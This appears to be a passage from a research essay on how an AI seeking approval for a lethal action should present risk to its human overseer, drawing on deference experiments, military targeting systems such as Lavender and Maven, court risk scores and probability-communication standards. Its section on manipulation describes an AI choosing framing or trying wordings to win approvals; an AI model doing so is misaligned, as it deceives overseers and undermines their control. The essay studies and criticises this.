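People who saw the usual reply couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the piece helped a great deal, even with no mention of uncertainty, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding "I'm not sure" to wrong moves helped further, but only the researchers could do that, since they knew which moves were wrong. When the model's own uncertainty determined which moves got the "I'm not sure", many right moves got it too. Compared with the description alone, this lowered acceptance of right moves by 19 points and of wrong moves by only 7.

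About 36% of the moves in the exchanges were right. If participants judged moves in that proportion, the model's statements of doubt would reduce the share they accepted from about 65% to 54%, while the share they judged correctly would go from 56% to 54%. The lower acceptance rate would reflect more suspicion of all moves rather than more careful judgment. The same could happen at the plant if an AI added "this estimate is uncertain" to every request. Officers would probably approve less often without getting better at recognizing the nights when venting was a mistake.

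### Who feels responsible

The prospect of being blamed for a harmful action is one reason for an overseer to examine a request carefully before approving it. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how people's sense of responsibility depends on the options an AI leaves open. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone, which ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. The AI showed no probabilities, and the only possible harm was a crash in the simulation.

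In the last round every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. People who had only one action available felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had caused the crash less and understood the situation less. People with two, four or six options did not differ significantly from each other. People seem to feel responsible as long as they have some real choice, and extra options add little.

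The AI always left the best action available in the first nine rounds, so people with only one option made better decisions than the rest. Those with two or four options did no better than those with all six. In this experiment, having a choice made people feel responsible for their decisions, but the AI's help improved decisions only when it left people no choice.

A request to approve or refuse is similar to the one-option version of the experiment, in which people rejected the AI's only action in about 3% of decisions. But rejecting everything could not save the drone, whereas if an officer refuses to vent, there will usually be no explosion that night. The important factor may be whether the officer sees refusing as a real option. A request worded only as "one to save a thousand" hardly presents it as one. If the request also includes the 0.83% chance of an explosion and the possibility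 of having an engineer inspect the valve, the officer has at least three real options and is more likely to feel responsible for choosing among them.

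## Evidence from targeting systems and court risk scores in use

Military commanders and judges often have a computer's estimate in front of them when they decide whether to harm real people. Researchers can seldom run experiments on these decisions, so they mostly compare periods, places or officials, which usually differ in several ways at once.

### How numbers enter a strike decision

Three numbers can affect whether a strike goes ahead: a confidence score for the target's identification, an estimate of how many civilians would die, and a limit above which a more senior person must approve the strike.

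American doctrine on the second number appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). Planners first identify the target and check whether civilians or protected buildings are within the weapon's reach. They then look for a different weapon or method that would spare them. If some civilians would still be in danger, planners estimate the casualties, roughly as follows:

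estimated casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them killed or injured

In a hypothetical case, a blast would reach 1,000 square metres of an apartment block and injure or kill half the people there. If planners assume two people per 100 square metres by day and five at night, they would estimate 10 casualties by day and 25 at night. These densities are for a type of building, and nobody has counted the people in this one. According to the doctrine itself, the method is not an exact science and leaves out people who happen to be passing.

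During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times article *U.S. Air Raids in '02 Prepared for War in Iraq* (Gordon, 2003) reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and Rumsfeld approved them all. The limit may still have saved lives if planners redesigned or dropped other strikes to stay below 30, but we can't tell that from the number of requests.

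When approval depends on a numerical limit, the estimate determines who makes the decision, an effect the experiments didn't test. A strike with an estimate of 29 deaths could go ahead without Rumsfeld's approval, while one with an estimate of 31 could not, although no planner can predict deaths that closely. An error of two or three deaths can therefore keep a request from the person most likely to question it, even if no one finds the number convincing.

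### Lavender and the limits in Gaza

Israeli forces reportedly used all three kinds of number in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. For *'Lavender'*, a +972 Magazine investigation, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army adopted the system after a check on a sample of several hundred people found it about 90% accurate. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

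If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, the system had wrongly marked 3,700 people. The true number could be higher, because Abraham's sources said that the score needed to count as a militant changed over time. Lowering it adds people with weaker evidence against them, so an error rate measured at one cutoff doesn't apply at a lower one. An average of 90% is also a poor guide to a particular person's case, since someone just above the cutoff is probably more likely to have been marked by mistake than someone with a score of 98.

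According to the same officers, the army at first permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) that an order on the day of the attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier conflicts the limit had rarely reached ten.

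The limit on civilian deaths per strike could matter more than the rate of misidentified targets. Suppose 100 strikes each kill the target and 20 civilians, and 10% of the targets are misidentified. The strikes would kill 90 militants and 2,010 civilians, including the ten wrong targets. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and spare 210 civilians. Lowering the number of civilians killed alongside each target to ten would spare 1,000. Better software can't determine what the limit should be, and experts on the law and ethics of war disagree widely about acceptable tolls.

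The civilian estimates were also weak. Abraham's sources said that a program took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house of ten counted as five. But families tend to leave together, so such a house is more likely to hold ten people or none. Under a limit of five, all these houses would pass, including those with ten people still inside. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise examined four digital tools that the Israeli army used to estimate how many civilians were in an area, to time attacks and to classify people as civilians or combatants, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

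The Israeli army disputes much of this. It denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", which Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes. It said analysts must examine each target independently. The army acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after the attack, but said its forces had followed the law.

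Outsiders can't check whether the anonymous officers or the army described the reviews more accurately. Even if the officers are right, their accounts don't show that a score made anyone more willing to approve a strike. The limits rose at the start of a war, just after the deadliest attack in Israel's history, and officers might have approved many of the same strikes from a handwritten list.

### Maven and the Iran war

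The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026). It grew into Palantir's Maven Smart System, which generates targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks the system's tools support. The same system may therefore both identify a target and estimate how many other people would die in a strike.

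Image-recognition software normally gives each detection a confidence score and hides detections below a chosen cutoff. An officer can read such a score as a probability only if it is well calibrated, and the Pentagon has published no calibration figures for Maven. Pigman reports that the Pentagon also declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran.

The best-known test result, reported in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, is that as of 2024 Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%. Identifying an object is only one step towards a strike, so this doesn't mean that 40% of strikes would hit the wrong thing, and the software may have improved since. The accuracy of analysts who work with Maven would be a more useful figure. They could do better than 84% if they caught most of its mistakes, or worse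 than they would alone if they deferred to it as readily as people deferred to the robot in the drone experiment.

The US military used Maven on a very large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and over 13,000 by the time Foreign Policy published *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). Just Security describes a sworn declaration in which the Pentagon's AI chief said a version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven's workflows for hitting 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

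The pace of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Militaries draw up target lists before a war, and many people can work on them at once. If 50 teams had shared the first day's targets equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Without knowing how many people checked the targets, or when, nobody can infer from the pace that approval was a formality.

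Chatham House reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Cooper added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports that other commanders draw a similar line between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. These statements cover who makes the final decision, which in the drone experiment was always the participant, but not how carefully that person checks.

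At a congressional hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes on a greater role, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In April, *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) had argued that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military operations, rather than autonomy itself. A guaranteed minimum time for review would help only if it were long enough. Five seconds would prevent reflexive approval and give an officer time to read "92% confidence, 4 civilians", but not to ask where either number came from.

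### The school at Minab

The first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iran says at least 168 people died, most of them schoolchildren. Klare cites a New York Times report that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The building had once been part of the military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, according to Defense One.

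Sources disagree about whether AI contributed to the strike. In late March, Chatham House noted that nobody had confirmed that AI helped plan or carry it out. Defense One argues that Maven let the process run faster than people could validate its steps. RUSI attributes the strike to faulty historical data and calls it a human error, but says AI tools "almost certainly" helped with tracking, modelling or the choice of weapon.

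Both explanations could be right, since people failed to update the record and the speed of the campaign may have removed a chance to notice the error. But the record had been wrong for about ten years, so a slower review might have missed it too. The case for blaming speed would be much stronger if investigators found a check that planners normally make but skipped this time.

An exact casualty estimate would not have helped if it relied on the same outdated record. Planners expect different numbers of people in a military building and in a school, so an estimate based on the building's former military use could be precise and still wrong. A confidence score could also mislead, since software might identify the right building with near certainty without showing who was inside. Public sources don't show what figures, if any, the approving commander saw.

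### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven was in use long before the Iran war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. This is a rare public case in which an AI's detection led directly to a lethal decision. Shabibi's account includes no confidence score, so the alert alone may have been enough for the commander to call in the attack.

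Shabibi also compared civilian harm in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The strike and death counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
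| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could be chance, given so few strikes. Shabibi's main conclusion is that the figures don't support the claim that AI made strikes safer for civilians, and this is correct, but they are also weak evidence that AI made each strike more dangerous.

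Maven, which the Pentagon built to find more targets and find them faster, could have increased the number of strikes, but looser rules for strikes are a strong rival explanation. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the number in the year before. Maven did not reach Somalia until Trump's first year was nearly over.

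The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi couldn't compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules. The investigation acknowledges this and names the policy changes as other likely causes. It also couldn't examine whether commanders saw a number or how exact it was.

Nobody can establish whether the estimates given to commanders were accurate without an agreed count of the people killed, and in Somalia that count is disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five. Checking will become harder because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

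### How judges use risk scores

Courts keep much better records. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime. Release and detention can each hurt someone, as with parole, but court records later show whether a released defendant came back or was arrested again. The scores usually come from simple formulas that add up points for facts such as past convictions. One widely used formula, the Public Safety Assessment, gives scores from 1 to 6. Studies of these tools compare decisions made with and without a score or a recommendation, so they don't test whether exact probabilities affect decisions differently from rounded ones.

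Kentucky made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011, and its law favoured release without a cash payment for people at low or moderate risk. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined more than a million criminal cases there. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90% of defendants would have been released at once without paying. Judges granted such release to about 29% when they first set bail. The law changed how judges set bail, but it produced only a small increase in releases, and the change faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial rose slightly.

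Judges in Virginia also often departed from the recommendations of a risk score meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the score influenced sentences, but it found no clear reduction in imprisonment or reoffending. Judges departed from the score partly because it treated young people as high-risk, whereas they tended to see youth as a reason for leniency. An official may therefore accept that a probability is accurate and still reject the action it seems to support.

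These findings are evidence against the idea that officials simply do what a computer suggests. But that may be because judges, unlike the plant officer, handle similar cases every day, have firm habits and can face public anger if someone they release commits a violent crime. Recommendations still have some influence, perhaps partly because they shift blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2023) compares bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the information in the score. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision turns out badly. An AI's request to vent gas could protect an officer in the same way, whether it gives the risk as "0.83%" or "about 1%".

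Overriding a score can be a mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. These results are partly estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers based the estimates on differences in how often judges release people.

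In all these comparisons, officials who often agree with a computer may be deferring to it or responding to the same facts. A judge who sees a high score and orders detention might have done so anyway, because the criminal record that raised the score was also in the file. Low agreement doesn't prove that the score had no effect, since a judge might have been further from the recommendation without it.

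A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose which case files would include the Public Safety Assessment. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed nearly 1,900 of these cases and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same trial, found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions and that the formula alone generally did worse than the judge. Angelova and colleagues reached a different result, but the two projects studied different courts and counted mistakes differently.

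Randomization can show the average effect of a score across a group of cases, but not whether a particular defendant would have been released if the judge hadn't seen it. One Wisconsin court is also a narrow basis for predictions about commanders. Armies could get better evidence by having two officers independently review the same proposed strike, one with the AI's figures and one with only the underlying evidence. Repeating this over many proposals, and randomly choosing which officer sees the figures, would measure how often the numbers change an authorization when the target is real.

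## How an AI should present uncertainty to the person who decides

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and doctors have guidelines for telling people how likely something is. These guidelines cover most of the choices an AI would face in presenting uncertainty when it asks permission to kill a worker, although nobody wrote them for that purpose. Researchers have tested some of the guidelines on readers.

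### Rules that already exist

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires American intelligence analysts who describe a probability in words to use a seven-step scale, from "remote" (1–5%) to "nearly certain" (95–99%). The plant's 0.83% is below the scale's lowest range. If the AI called it "remote" anyway and the officer took that to mean 3%, the middle of the range, the expected ratio would look like 30 instead of 8.3.

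The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. A coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They must describe their sources, state their most important assumptions, consider other explanations and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their judgment. They must not shape an assessment to promote a policy. An AI that asks to vent gas, by contrast, both supplies the estimate and proposes the action.

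*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out similar scales for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the evidence and how far it agrees. The likelihood terms overlap. "Unlikely" covers 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%, so all three correctly describe 0.83%.

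The IPCC also ties the exactness of an estimate to the strength of the evidence, a rule that would suit the plant. Authors who know only the direction of an effect give only that. With better evidence they give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and at best a full distribution. A single probability requires high confidence. An AI whose main evidence is one explosion in 120 faults would hardly meet that standard, so it would have to give a range. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to consider assessing a cause and its effect separately. The plant's AI would then estimate how likely the fault is to be real and, separately, how likely a real fault is to lead to an explosion.

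Medical rules focus on how to present numbers. NICE, which publishes guidance for health services in England, tells clinicians to give absolute risks, such as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, rather than only saying that a risk has doubled. They should also use the same denominator when comparing risks, describe both outcomes (97 of 100 treatments succeed and 3 fail) and discuss the option of no treatment. "One to save a thousand" has the same flaw as "this pill halves your risk", because both omit the initial risk.

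*Communicating Numbers to Your Patients* (2025) recommends "13 out of 100" or "13 percent" over "1 in 8". It also advises against the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must have a treatment for one of them to benefit. The plant's equivalent is 120, since officers would have to vent on about 120 such nights, killing 120 workers, to prevent one explosion. Most people find this kind of figure difficult to understand, although it is a striking way to express the harm of venting.

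These medical rules are for patients deciding about risks to themselves, but the officer decides whether someone else dies. NICE's guideline also doesn't cover unexpected emergencies that need immediate life-saving care. Its advice on numbers therefore applies to the plant better than its advice on holding a conversation.

### What readers make of the words

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean good odds and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion, although the general who wrote the report had expected readers to understand "not too good". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts the episode as an example of the harm vague language can do.

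Organizations adopt fixed vocabularies to prevent such misunderstandings, but readers often ignore the official meanings. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues analysed how people in Britain and Australia interpreted probability phrases in sentences from an IPCC report. Although the readers could consult the IPCC's table of meanings as they read, only 27% of the British estimates and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official range for the phrase.

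Ho and colleagues then used answers from about 340 Americans to build vocabularies based on what people already mean by the words. In the more successful version, "likely" covered 40–75%, while the IPCC's range starts at 66%, and "very unlikely" covered 0–15% instead of the IPCC's 0–10%. About 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones fell within the new ranges. A similar exercise with intelligence analysts also improved on the official American and British vocabularies, whose definitions differed for every phrase.

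Some of the improvement probably came from wider bands, which are easier to hit. But wide bands are no use for rare disasters. If "very unlikely" can mean anything from 0 to 15%, the expected ratio at the plant can be anything from 0 to 150.

People understand a probability word such as "likely" much better when its numeric range is in the same sentence than when it is in a separate table. In an experiment, about 1,200 Americans and Canadians saw NATO's table of probability words and their ranges, then read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. When the forecast contained only a word, the median interpretation was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". People came much closer to the intended meaning when the forecast also gave the word's range, such as 60% to 90% for "likely". They did just as well when it gave only the range.

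A range that defines a word can also mislead. If the officer reads "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)", the range looks like the AI's own margin of error, although it only defines the phrase.

Medical research also supports using numbers. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten trials and found that words led people to overestimate the risk of side effects. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) drew on 316 papers and found strong evidence for avoiding verbal probabilities, "1 in X" and relative risks, and for keeping denominators the same. At the plant, a word that makes an explosion seem likelier than it is would encourage the person deciding to approve venting, so a number should protect the worker.

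Confidence levels seem to confuse people even more than likelihood terms do. A 2019 paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), released later, found that senior officials had struggled with confidence levels, and that stating confidence and likelihood in separate sentences had not ended the confusion. It calls it nonsensical, for example, to say that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen but that analysts have "low confidence" in that judgment. Many analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" confidence by default.

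The problem appeared again in the 2017 intelligence report on Russian interference in the US election. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Friedman and colleagues point out that the report's key judgments used none of the official likelihood terms, so a reader could easily take "moderate" to mean "less likely".

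Climate scientists have had similar trouble. *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied their uncertainty framework inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of intelligence assessments says in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the field's official scale.

Weak evidence for the 0.83% means that the true chance of an explosion could be higher or lower. If the plant's AI wrote that it had "low confidence" in the figure, the officer might conclude that the chance was even lower. "One explosion in 120 recorded faults" is more informative and harder to misread.

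### How much to round

Rounding an estimate can remove information as well as false precision. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They sorted the forecasts into bands, replaced each with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier scores, where lower is better. The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

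| Bands used | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, as in ICD 203 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two, like "we judge" that it will or won't happen | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Coarser bands lost more accuracy, and the best forecasters lost the most. Superforecasters' percentage losses look enormous partly because their error scores were already so low. Ordinary forecasters lost very little accuracy with the official seven-step scale.

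This is good evidence against reducing an estimate to "low risk". The study can't show whether "0.83%" is better than "about 1%", because about three-quarters of the original forecasts were multiples of five, but the effect of rounding can be calculated. If the true chance is p and the AI states q, the expected Brier score is higher by (q − p)² than if it had stated p. If p is 0.83%, stating 1% makes the score about 0.04% worse. Stating 7%, roughly the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, makes it nearly 50% worse.

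A 0.04% loss in accuracy is negligible, but rounding to 1% could still change the decision of an officer with a threshold of 9. "About 0.8%" avoids most of this problem and is just as easy to read. For small probabilities, keeping one significant digit makes more sense than rounding to the nearest whole percent.

Whether an estimate's small digits deserve attention depends on who produced it. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of rounding forecasts to seven equal bands. Among the most extreme forecasts, those below about 14% or above 86%, rounding improved the median score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5% but worsened the average by 3.4%. For superforecasters, it worsened the median by 32% and the average by 86%. Ordinary forecasters are probably overconfident at the extremes, so rounding harms their scores less. The best AI systems now match superforecasters on one benchmark, which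 is a reason to keep the 0.8%, but no AI has a long record of forecasting plant explosions.

### Showing a range

A range shows how uncertain an estimate is, which a rounded number doesn't, and it seems to reduce trust very little. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range beside a figure such as the unemployment rate noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Trust fell more when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as by saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants didn't have to approve anything, so the experiments don't show whether an overseer would act on a range or ignore it.

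People can also read a range selectively. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) found that people's worldviews affected which values in a range they thought most likely. The effect was weaker when a picture showed which values were more likely. An officer who dreads killing the worker could settle on 0.05%, while one who has lived through an explosion could settle on 2%. Other research by Dieckmann and colleagues found that people interpret a range more consistently if it comes with a best estimate. "About 0.8%, but possibly as low as 0.05% or as high as 2%" should therefore be better than giving only the two ends.

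The AI should also explain where the ends of its range come from. One explosion in 120 faults gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.02% to 4.6%. If the AI gives a narrower range, it must be relying on other evidence, and the officer needs to know what that evidence is. The officer could do little tonight to narrow an interval that comes from old records, because narrowing it would take data from many more faults.

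Sometimes, though, the ends of a range correspond to different explanations. For example, the risk might be 0.05% if a gauge is faulty and 2% if the fault it shows is real. If the AI names both explanations, the officer can ask an engineer to find out which is true. An officer told only "between 0.05% and 2%" might not know there is anything to check.

### What else a request could contain

The simplest addition to a request for approval is the chance that the benefit will occur, written next to the number of people it would save. Nobody seems to have compared requests with and without this figure. In the closest evidence, from Ryazanov and colleagues, participants were far less willing to kill to remove an unlikely danger than a certain one. The medical evidence against relative risks also supports including the chance, because relative risks leave out the same kind of information.

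Studies have only partly tested the effect of describing the evidence behind the figure. In the puzzle experiment, a precise description of the piece helped people more than the model's own statements of doubt did. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two displays for checking long answers from a language model. One marked how confident the model was, and the other explained why particular claims were doubtful and suggested what to do about them. People checked more efficiently with the second display and found the work less demanding. The study had only 18 participants and none of them had to authorize anything, but it supports telling readers what they can do about each doubt.

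Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. For example, car salespeople accepted an oddly exact price once the seller gave reasons that nobody could check. An AI should therefore cite facts that the officer can verify, such as the number of recorded faults or the current pressure.

Surveys indirectly support offering the option to wait. When Sagan and Valentino's scenario included a peace deal as a third choice, support for a nuclear strike fell. This evidence is indirect because the deal was an alternative to violence rather than a delay, and the survey didn't involve AI. An AI that mentions waiting must also explain the downside of the delay. At the plant, waiting for an inspection is a good idea if it takes 15 minutes but not if it takes an hour.

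The AI could tell the officer how many plans it compared, though this is untested. Doing so would warn the officer about the optimizer's curse, which means that the best-looking of many estimates tends to be too favourable. But few people could work out the right correction in their heads, so the AI should correct the estimate first and report the number of plans as background. The number can also mislead, because a hundred plans may be small variations on one idea.

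The last proposal is to ask for the officer's view before showing the AI's. Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly suggest that IPCC authors write down their own assessments before a group discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before revealing its answer. People also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most.

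This protection has limits, because people in the drone experiment always gave their own answer first and the robot still changed many of their minds. An officer's own probability estimate may also be poor, since the officials Friedman tested did worse on average than someone who always answered 50%. Asking the officer what the gauge shows and whether the fault looks real may be more useful than asking for a percentage.

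### Whether choosing a format is manipulation

Several of these proposals would probably lower approval of venting. A serious objection is that an AI that chooses its wording for that purpose is manipulating the officer, just as it would be if it chose the wording to get a yes. If the officer believes in maximizing expected value, a format that scares them away from venting makes them act against their own principles and leads to more than seven additional deaths on average.

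No format is neutral, so an AI can't avoid influencing the officer, but it can avoid choosing its words to get a particular answer. Clinicians were almost twice as likely to refuse to discharge Mr. Jones if they saw his risk as a frequency instead of a percentage, and no third wording would have revealed what they "really" thought. The lack of a neutral format is a common reply to the objection, but it doesn't answer it, because it would equally excuse an AI that tried every wording and kept the one that won the most approvals.

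A good format helps officers tell justified requests from unjustified ones. Designers could test a format by asking officers in calm conditions what would justify killing a worker, then showing them invented faults, some that meet their standard and some that don't. The best format would produce the largest gap in approval between the two groups. One that lowered approval equally for both would only make officers more reluctant.

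If the plant's operator fixes one template before any fault occurs, the AI can't adapt its wording to the officer on duty. The operator may itself prefer one answer, for example because an explosion would cost it more than a worker's death, but officers, unions and regulators can check a fixed template much more easily than wording that changes every night. Describing both outcomes, as NICE recommends, also makes it harder to steer people by emphasizing only one.

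### What developers and the EU require

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about how confident they are. It treats a false impression as deception if the model creates it on purpose through selective framing, even when every statement is true. Anthropic also suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This check suits the plant well, because an AI could tell the officer, "I showed you both outcomes so that you could compare them," but could hardly say, "I left out the probability because you might have refused."

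OpenAI's current rules, described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), list five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to human intent, and make its models subject to human oversight. In October, OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance and now relies more on the model's judgment. Neither company's principles determine whether an AI should present a risk as a percentage or a frequency, but they would count against saying "one to save a thousand" when the AI knows that the thousand will probably be safe anyway.

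Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't prescribe a format for probabilities, but an officer who reads only "one to save a thousand" can't interpret the output correctly, even if it is easy to refuse.

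The Act was originally due to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 wouldn't cover a request to approve an air strike.

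### The plant request, line by line

None of the six possible forms of the original request, from "unlikely but possible" to "one to save a thousand", contained enough information for the officer to decide well. The version below assumes that the gauge is 60% likely to be faulty, that an engineer needs 15 minutes to inspect the valve, and that the AI compared 100 plans. Evidence supports some parts of this version, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

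| Line of the request | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "What does the gauge on your desk show? Do you think the fault is real?" | The officer forms a view before seeing the AI's figures. |
| "Venting will kill one worker, who cannot get out in time." | The officer sees the certain harm on its own, and not as one side of a ratio. |
| "Without venting, about 80 of every 10,000 faults like this would cause an explosion (0.8%). About 9,920 would not." | The figure has one significant digit. The line gives both outcomes, and includes a percentage because a frequency alone may exaggerate the danger. |
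| "An explosion would kill about 1,000 people. Venting would prevent it." | The number at risk follows its probability, so the officer is less likely to read it as a certain rescue. |
| "The gauge is probably faulty (60%). If so, the figure is about 5 in 10,000 (0.05%). If the fault is real, it is about 200 in 10,000 (2%)." | The officer learns what the range depends on and can compare figures with the same denominator. |
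| "The main evidence is one explosion in 120 recorded faults. A second would have doubled the estimate." | This shows how weak the evidence is without using a confidence level, and the officer can check the records. |
| "An engineer can inspect the valve in 15 minutes. The chance of an explosion in that time is about 2 in 10,000 (0.02%)." | The officer can weigh the benefit of waiting against its cost. Inspecting first saves about 0.13 lives on average compared with venting at once. |
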